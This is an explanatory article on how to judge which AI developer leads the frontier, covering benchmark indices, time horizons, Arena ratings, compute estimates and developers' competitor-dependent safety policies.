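# How to tell which AI developer leads the frontier, and what it means when one withholds its best model

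## What does it mean to lead at the AI frontier?

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. In late 2026 three companies dominate discussion of the frontier: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. Governments, investors, customers and journalists judge who is ahead from what they can see, such as test scores, chips, staff, speed of research, revenue and numbers of users. These signs often suggest different leaders. They also reveal little about models that a developer has trained but does not offer to the public, which may be its best.

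Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and performs the tasks its developer cares about. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody asks it a question. Both use computing power, or "compute", which people count either in chips or in the total arithmetic operations of a training run. Many chips can do either job, so a developer that is short of them has to choose between serving customers and building the next model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models.

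### Two scoreboards

Two commentators described the field as a race between two companies, but they named different pairs. Parekh (2026) named Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI*, a newsletter post of 26 November subtitled "Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard". Pejic (2026) named Anthropic and Google, with OpenAI falling behind, in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, a Fortune commentary of 4 December. The main evidence they share is revenue.

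| What the evidence bears on | Parekh: Anthropic and OpenAI | Pejic: Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Best public models level at about 174 on an independent index | Model quality, which Pejic expects to follow from cash |
| Resources | Compute commitments: Anthropic about $895 billion, OpenAI about $750 billion | Anthropic's $107 billion of fresh capital; Google's own chips and cloud |
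| Market | Annualised revenue: Anthropic $81 billion, OpenAI heading for about $70 billion; same top list price | Third-quarter revenue: Anthropic $17 billion, OpenAI $10 billion; Google's reach through search and smartphones |
| Investors' expectations | Anthropic worth about $1.2 trillion, OpenAI $1.25 trillion | Anthropic's flotation priced at $1.5 trillion, against an expected $2 trillion |

The rows of the table correspond to different meanings of "leading". A developer has a capability lead if it has the most capable model in existence, whether or not the public can use it. It has a resource lead if it has the most of what the next model needs, such as computing power, researchers and money. It has a market lead if it has the most revenue or users. One company can hold all three leads, or different companies can hold them. A company's valuation reflects what investors expect its position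 in these areas to be, and is not itself a lead.

The tie at 174 that Parekh reports is the only direct evidence of capability in the table. The scores come from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and they cover only publicly available models. Parekh also reports that OpenAI has an unreleased model that outscores everything it sells on the company's internal measure, so the tie does not show whether the developers' best models are equally capable.

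Pejic's case against OpenAI rests mainly on its finances, not on how good its models are in December 2026. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, accounting differences aside. Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market, while OpenAI would probably have to list at less than its last private valuation. Google has other businesses to pay its bills. Pejic links money to models with a single premise, that cash "often translates linearly to model quality", and this is the weakest part of the argument. Meta is a counterexample. In December 2025 Axios' *Why AI's winners won't be decided by benchmarks* described Meta as a company that generated large amounts of cash and went on an expensive hiring spree after its Llama models had fallen behind. Money may well be necessary at the frontier, but it didn't keep Meta from falling behind.

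The two commentators also consider different timeframes. Parekh mostly compares where the companies stand now, while Pejic forecasts who can afford to keep up. A developer can be ahead while a rival improves faster. Suppose one developer stands at 174 points on some index and gains 14 points a year, while a rival stands at 170 and gains 20. At those rates, the rival catches up in eight months. Someone who says the first developer leads and someone who says the rival is winning can both be right.

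Some measures can show how fast a developer is improving but not whether it is ahead of its rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own record of log-perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word in a text, so lower is better. As Parekh reads the chart, the score fell about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years together. That is good evidence that OpenAI's underlying models began to improve faster, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has passed Anthropic, because each company computes the score on its own data.

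Any answer also needs a date, because the lead can change within months. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from spring 2026, recounts how OpenAI looked unstoppable through the autumn of 2025, how Google then took the lead, and how Anthropic had overtaken it by spring, just before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and climbed back up the benchmarks. The basis for the lead changed too. Google led because its models outperformed OpenAI's and because of its market share, while Anthropic led largely because of business revenue after its coding tool took off. Valuations change even faster. Parekh scored the two companies' values as roughly even on 26 November, but the tie lasted less than a week. By 1 December, according to Pejic, Anthropic's shares had risen from about $82 to more than $110, which would raise its value from $1.2 trillion to about $1.6 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

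### From internal use to downloadable weights

A developer can lead in capability with a model that nobody outside the company has used, so it matters how widely each model has been released. Some models are used only internally. Staff may use such a model for coding and research, or run it as an agent, while outsiders have little beyond the developer's word for what it can do, though they get a partial view of some of these models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than the models it has already analysed publicly. This commitment does not cover an internal model that is only somewhat better.

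The next level is limited access, where a developer releases a model to selected customers, partners or governments. Anthropic's history of its policy (2026) describes an October 2024 plan to vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use, and to adjust a model's safeguards for those who pass. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to deploy without further protection, lists "trust-based access" among the possible safeguards against malicious users. Partners can test the model and may be free to report their findings, so outsiders learn more than they would about an internal model, though only from a small, hand-picked group.

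A public model is one that anyone can use, free or for payment, usually with safeguards that refuse or block dangerous requests. Anyone can run benchmarks on it, but the results reflect the model and its safeguards together, so a refusal can look like an inability. For this reason, OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities using a version that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings. High capability doesn't by itself keep a model off the market. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached, and responded with stronger safeguards for release.

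In the most open kind of release, a developer publishes the model's weights for download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, study it and retrain it, even to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't undo the release. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing the weights is a big enough change to require new tests, which should include retraining the model as an attacker would.

### Rules that depend on who is ahead

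Guessing wrong about which developer leads costs a company that buys AI money, and business leaders told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model. Who leads also matters for safety, because some developers have written policies that tie their actions to where their rivals stand.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is the most explicit. Versions before 2026 committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added an appendix of commitments related to competitors. One scenario, which Version 3.4 labels "Anthropic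 in the lead", applies when the company has a "highly capable" model or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

This commitment would apply only in rare circumstances. "Highly capable" means that Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or that automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Leading a public index would fall far short of either threshold. Anthropic would also need to know what its rivals are about to build, and it concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies. If OpenAI and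 Google keep strong models secret, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no such models are coming, so the commitment might never take effect, even if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Under the same appendix, if every competitor near that level can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic would match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary until it could. Anthropic also reserves the right to pause in circumstances the appendix doesn't mention.

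Opinions differ on how much the rewrite changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

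OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The framework covers systems that a rival might "develop or release", whereas the summary in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions only release. A rival's withheld model could therefore count under the framework, though it's hard to see how OpenAI would rigorously confirm anything about one. The clause may also change, since OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework,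 according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's Charter, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, contains an older promise that goes much further. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Because this is a forecast, the clause depends on a rival's rate of progress at least as much as on its present level.

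It's unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI's chief executive left it out of *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement dated 26 April, in which he expects only periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts". In *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026), Euronews took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Yet the Charter on the company's website still included the clause in mid-August. Altman also promises openness about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't say whether the clause still applies.

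Lawmakers regulate developers above a fixed threshold rather than ranking them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model has heavier duties as a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a well-run training job, so 100,000 of them would pass California's threshold in about a month.

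The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the model's provider must notify the European Commission. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the two regimes.

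Compute and revenue work well as legal thresholds because companies can measure them and regulators can check the figures. But both are crude measures of capability. Better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a new model just below a compute threshold can be more capable than an older one above it.

### Four tests for an indicator

The same four questions apply to any sign of leadership, whichever developer it favours. The first is whether it tracks capability, meaning that it would rise if the developer's models got better and stay the same if they didn't. The identical list prices on Parekh's scoreboard are a poor measure of capability, since a price also reflects costs and what competitors charge. Scores on hard and varied tasks are a much better measure.

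An indicator is also more useful if outsiders can measure it. Anyone can test a public model, but only OpenAI can recompute its log-perplexity figures, because the data are private. Outsiders can partly measure revenue, more accurately for some companies than for others. Pejic notes that much of Google's business AI comes bundled with its office software and cloud services, so a table of spending on AI models alone understates Google's AI business.

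Measures of leadership also describe a developer at different times. A developer can sign a contract for computing power years before releasing the model that uses it, benchmark scores arrive around the day of release, and revenue follows once customers have switched. Axios reported that within two weeks in spring 2026, OpenAI released a model that ranked near the top of key benchmarks, and the Wall Street Journal revealed that the company had missed its internal targets for revenue and users some months earlier. Both reports could be accurate because the benchmarks measured the new model, while the missed targets dated from before its release.

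The last question is how easily a developer can change the measurement without building a better model. It can train on questions that resemble a benchmark's, annualise its best month of revenue, or announce a commitment that it can later renegotiate. People usually watch for inflated figures, but the policies above also give developers a reason to understate their lead. Under Anthropic's policy, a company may have to wait if it thinks it is far ahead, but may carry on if it thinks the race is close. A developer can easily understate a model's capability without lying, because the model will score lower if the developer doesn't try very hard when testing it. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques can get more out of the same model.

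## Can benchmark scores show who has the best model?

Benchmark scores are the most direct evidence of capability that outsiders have, but a single benchmark can distinguish the best models only for a while. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the top tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* later reported a clear gap, with 88% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, then reported 98% for its new model, which no later model can beat by more than two points. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Comparing models over a longer period requires combining many benchmarks into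 one scale.

### How Epoch's index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known scale of this kind. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. A student who scores 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who scores 80% on an easy exam, but an average of raw marks would not show this.

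Epoch starts with a table of models and their benchmark scores. The table has many gaps, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them with a logistic function, which is an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero, so the expected score is 50%. A more capable model scores closer to 100% and a less capable one closer to 0%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability.

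Epoch then estimates all the unknown numbers together, looking for values that fit the scores in the table. This means that the difficulty of each benchmark is estimated from the scores, not set by Epoch's judgment. If models that score 80% on one benchmark usually score about 20% on another, the second must be harder. Epoch can then compare an old model tested only on the first with a new model tested only on the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes an early version of this approach that links capability to scores more simply, with scores rising roughly in a straight line between 0% and 100%.

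This procedure determines only the relative distances between models, so Epoch sets the units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call a model at 174 "3% better" than one at 169. Differences between scores are meaningful, however, because a ten-point gain is in theory equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

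The slopes show why a saturated benchmark contributes so little. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's scale, but their slopes differ. The first two rows below are Epoch's figures, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Model's capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
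|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

Between 140 and 150, ARC-AGI separates models much better than WeirdML does. Between 169 and 174, ARC-AGI scores differ by only half a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from noise, while WeirdML scores still differ by about four points. The scores of the best models therefore depend mostly on the few benchmarks that remain hard for them. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and as benchmarks saturate, the strongest models are the most likely to have too few scores in that range.

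### A five-point lead that lasted eight days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, *The Epoch Brief* reported that it had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has moved 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. At that rate, a five-point lead is a little over four months of progress. At the 6 points a year that Epoch estimates for non-reasoning models, it would be ten months.

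But on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch rated OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the top two models on the index.

The two figures are consistent. The frontier usually takes four months to climb five points, but a particular rival may need less time because its next model may be almost ready. OpenAI must have done most of its work before the eight days began. When developers release new models every few months, the gap between their public models depends heavily on who released last. A fairer measure is the delay between one developer reaching a score and the other matching it. For a score of 174, that delay was about a week.

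Error margins also matter for naming a leader. Epoch AI reports each score with a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the model's true capability if the statistical assumptions hold. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range spans almost seven points, or about six months of progress at the recent rate.

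Overlapping ranges don't always mean a tie, though. Suppose two models each have a range of three points either side of their score, and the errors are independent. If the scores are five points apart, there is about a 97% chance that the higher-scoring model is more capable. If they are two points apart, the chance is 78%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. Real errors are partly shared, because the models take many of the same tests, so Epoch's own probabilities are better where it publishes them. It began doing so in November 2026, after changing its statistical method. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

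It was reasonable to call Fable 5.2 the best public model on 11 November, but by 17 November the index no longer had a clear leader.

The scores also change after a model's release. Epoch AI warns that new results can shift the scores of old models, because it estimates all models together. When Lee first reported on GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, it had 166 points and Fable 5.1 had 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 by 23 October, and GPT-6 Astra was at 169 by November. The change of statistical method explains only part of this, since it moved recent models' scores by about one point on average. Two models can therefore be compared only with scores taken from the index on the same date. Comparing Fable 5.2's 174 with GPT-6 Astra's original 166 would give a lead of eight points, or nearly seven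 months.

A harder problem in naming one leader is that models are good at different things. The credible intervals are based on the assumption that a single number can describe a model, but that number can hide differences between subjects. In Lee's breakdown by subject, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but was three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, even though it was two points ahead overall.

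Other organisations combine different tests and get different winners. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on the same day that Epoch had the two models tied, ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra leads in robotics, building interactive 3D scenes and scientific research workflows, while Fable 5.2 leads in factual knowledge and on a hard physics benchmark. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite finding it bad at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields that the research firm SemiAnalysis picked because it expects frontier models to be most valuable there, such as chip design, law and biology. All three rankings can be accurate, because even good tests don't determine how much robotics should count against physics.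 A buyer who needs a model for software should therefore look at the software scores and ignore the total.

### Anthropic's own version of the index

Anthropic calculates a similar index, called the AECI, which it introduced in its risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI applies the same statistical method to a mix of public and internal benchmarks. Anthropic uses it mainly to check whether its own progress is speeding up.

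The two indices can give the same model different scores without either being wrong, because each score depends on the benchmarks and models used to build the index. Anthropic can add private tests that are still hard for its newest models, and it can include models that Epoch has no access to. It may also run the tests under different conditions, for instance without a public model's safeguards. Subtracting an ECI score from an AECI score is therefore meaningless.

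A developer's own index has advantages. Questions that never leave the company are less likely to end up in anyone's training data, and a long series of consistent measurements is good evidence of how fast that company is improving. But outsiders can't recalculate the index, and the developer chooses what goes in. The AECI can support a claim that one Claude model is better than another, but not that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI unless Anthropic has run OpenAI's models through the same tests, and OpenAI's best internal models aren't available for that.

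### Time horizons

ECI points have no everyday meaning. METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that does, namely the length of the tasks a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR takes a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then runs a model on all of them many times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

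chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours are the person's time, and the model may finish in minutes. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

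METR's formula closely resembles Epoch's. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty directly, by timing people on the tasks, while Epoch infers it from the scores. The two measures have moved together. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including many that the model fails. Tasks that take people days are expensive to create and time, so METR has few of them. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data, and small changes in the results can then shift the estimate a lot.

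Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours, and each doubling of a task's length raises the exponent in the formula by 0.6, which lowers the chance of success. A model that succeeds at 70% of the eight-hour tasks would have an estimated horizon of 21 hours, and one that succeeds at 80% would have an estimated horizon of 40 hours. If there were only ten tasks of that length, one extra success would be enough to move a model from 70% to 80% and almost double its estimate.

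METR's first time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR has since warned that its current tasks can't give reliable estimates above about 16 hours. An estimate well above that is good evidence that a model can do long tasks, but it can't reliably show that the model is better than another that is also above 16 hours. The measure now works worst for the newest models, which are the ones people most want to compare.

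### What users' votes measure

Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of a fixed set of questions. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts millions of these votes into ratings, using a formula like the one for chess players. The chance that model A's answer beats model B's is 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the votes and one with a 10-point lead wins 51%.

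This method doesn't saturate, because a better model can always win more votes against its rivals. It also tests models on the questions people actually ask. But while voters can tell whether an answer is clear and friendly, few will check a long proof or notice a security flaw in a program. Voters also tend to favor long and heavily formatted answers, a bias Arena now corrects for statistically.

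On this measure the top models are very close. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found in March 2026 that the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within about 25 points of one another. A model with a 25-point lead wins about 54% of votes. The best American model leads the best Chinese one by about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model around 56% of the time. The report also gives this lead as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because Arena's zero point is as arbitrary as Epoch's.

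Such small gaps make the leaderboard's rules important. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Some of the gain from this is luck. If a rating has a typical random error of ten points and a developer submits 27 equally good variants, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. That is most of the distance between first and fourth place in the *AI Index* figures. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the ratings differed by 17 points.

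They also found that access to Arena's data was unequal. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. In one experiment, training on this data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that resembles Arena. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with these developers. Arena disputed parts of the analysis and argued that private testing helps developers find out what people prefer. That may be true, but a result chosen from 27 attempts still can't be compared fairly with a result from one.

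When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised a second-place rating on Arena, but that rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when Arena tested it.

Betting odds on the best AI model often rest on the same ranking. Polymarket, a prediction market, has run monthly markets on which company has the best model and settled them using Arena's text leaderboard. The odds in these markets are a forecast of how visitors to one website will vote on the models available there, so they shouldn't be counted as evidence of a lead independent of the leaderboard.

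### Familiar questions and favourable conditions

Contamination occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's questions or answers during training, so its score partly reflects memory. *MathArena* (Balunović et al., 2025) tested models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems came out, before anyone could train on them. Comparison with those results showed strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, a popular competition. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard coding test built from real bugs in public software projects. OpenAI had found that all the leading models it checked, its own and its rivals', could reproduce details of some of the tasks or their original solutions from memory. It had also found faulty grading in most of the problems it audited.

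A developer can raise a model's score without any leak by training it on tasks that resemble the benchmark's. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. If so, its index understates how far behind these models are. Benchmarks can also be poorly made. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch reviewed eight in October 2026 and could verify one. It judged three flawed and lacked the information to rate the other four.

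Combining 41 benchmarks limits the effect of one leaked test if the benchmarks' errors are unrelated, but it doesn't help if a developer trains for benchmarks in general. One way to check for this is to test models on work that nobody designed as a benchmark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. In November, Hong repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard for an employee. Tasks from a single organisation can't show which developer leads, but these results suggest that near-perfect benchmark scores exaggerate how much of a real job the models can do.

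Developers also choose which results to announce and how to run the tests. OpenAI's launch announcement gave GPT-6 Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, recorded 99.9% with an adapter for the model's provider but 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes a model its tasks and carries out its actions. The setup alone changed the score by about 37 points, far more than the usual gap between first place and second. The higher score is evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do in favourable conditions, but a comparison with a rival that used the standard harness should use the lower one.

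Epoch accepts some results from developers and acknowledges that they may be cherry-picked. It reduces this risk by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they favor the developer.

Scores also depend on how much computing power a model spends on each question. Most leading models have an adjustable effort setting, and at higher settings they produce more text before answering, which takes longer and costs more. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Fable 5.1 at 65 points for $2.72 per task on its second-highest setting, and the highest setting cost $1.04 more. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 for $2.34. In November, Fable 5.2 also scored 65, at an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). Fable 5.2 generated almost four times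 as much text as the median model.

Fable 5.2 may have been better than Fable 5.1 even though both scored 65. Artificial Analysis evidently made its index harder between September and November, because Opus 5 scored 63 in September and the newer Opus 5.5 scored only 59 in November. The costs aren't comparable across the two dates either. In the November edition, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra for about 15% of the cost per task. A ranking at maximum effort favours developers whose models can make use of a lot of computing power, so a customer with a fixed budget might find a different model best.

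Safeguards can distort the results in the opposite direction. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a question to Fable 5, testers who used the model through its programming interface got a refusal. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that they could count the question as failed or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this affected 9% of the tasks on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Fable 5 scored 53% there and led by just over seven points, so the way testers handled flagged questions could have changed its score by as much as its whole lead. Some evaluators tried to measure capability, meaning what Fable 5 could do by itself, while others measured what a customer would get.

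### Brilliant answers and simple mistakes

Two models with the same average can differ in how often they fail at easy things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as solved only if the model was right every time, on repeated tries and on slightly altered versions.

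The second figure is more informative for a model that works unsupervised. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 54% chance of completing a 20-step job without a mistake. Mistakes are also unevenly spread, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance without showing its worst.

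A new model can also be less reliable than the one it replaces. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's general index but three points lower on its index for coding agents, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about software. In Artificial Analysis's separate test of factual knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time when it didn't know the answer, although only Fable 5.2 got more answers right. The choice between models could reasonably depend on whether someone cares more about getting correct facts or avoiding false ones.

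### Only models that outsiders can test

Better questions and stricter rules would fix many of these faults, but a public leaderboard would still rank only models that people outside the developer can test. Epoch lists a model only once it has at least four informative scores, and Arena ranks only models that can answer its visitors. In June 2026 evaluators could argue about how to score Fable 5, but they couldn't independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public.

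Outsiders sometimes test a model before its release. Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 before its launch, and Meta tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. In both cases the developer chose to grant access, and Arena's rules at the time also let developers keep disappointing results off the leaderboard. If a developer doesn't submit a much stronger internal model for testing, that model has no effect on the developer's ranking.

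Public scores therefore give only a minimum for how capable each developer's best model is. The tie at 174 couldn't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI had the better internal model, or whether Google, whose Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, had something better that it hadn't released.

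## Does the developer with the most computing power lead?

A developer can hide a model far more easily than the data centres behind it. Satellites photograph the buildings, and part of the cost appears in company accounts. Outsiders can therefore estimate a developer's computing power even when they can't test its best model, so compute is good evidence of a resource lead. It is harder to tell whether compute is also evidence of a capability lead, partly because people use "compute" for several different quantities.

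### What "compute" can mean

To compare AI developers' computing power, we need to know how many chips each has available for its AI work, whoever owns them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the computing power they used. Google owned the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 chips, but it rents many of its chips to cloud customers, including Anthropic, and needs others for products such as search and advertising.

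The computation in a single training run is a separate quantity. It depends on how many chips work on the run and for how long, and researchers usually approximate it with a simple formula:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments it learns from, takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or about 65 days on 16,000 H100s. Meta used that many H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, one of the largest training runs known at the time. A developer with a million H100s could do about 60 such runs at once.

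The distance between data centres makes it hard for a developer to use all its computing power on one model. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio consists of 27 data centres on six campuses. A signal takes 1 to 10 microseconds to cross one region of the cluster, but at least 500 to reach a site 100 kilometres away. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Meta can run the first stage of training synchronously only within one region, though it can spread later stages around the world.

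Developers also divide their chips between research and customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. This split can matter as much as the total. If Anthropic used two-thirds of its chips for research, it had about 790,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, compared with roughly 870,000 at OpenAI, whose total was almost 50% larger. A developer without enough chips to serve customers may also have to hold back a finished model.

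### How outsiders count the chips

The latest figures by developer are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published in September 2026. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models and now belongs to SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own figures for its power capacity |
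| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Chip sales to Google and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Chip sales to Meta and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The known size of its data centres |

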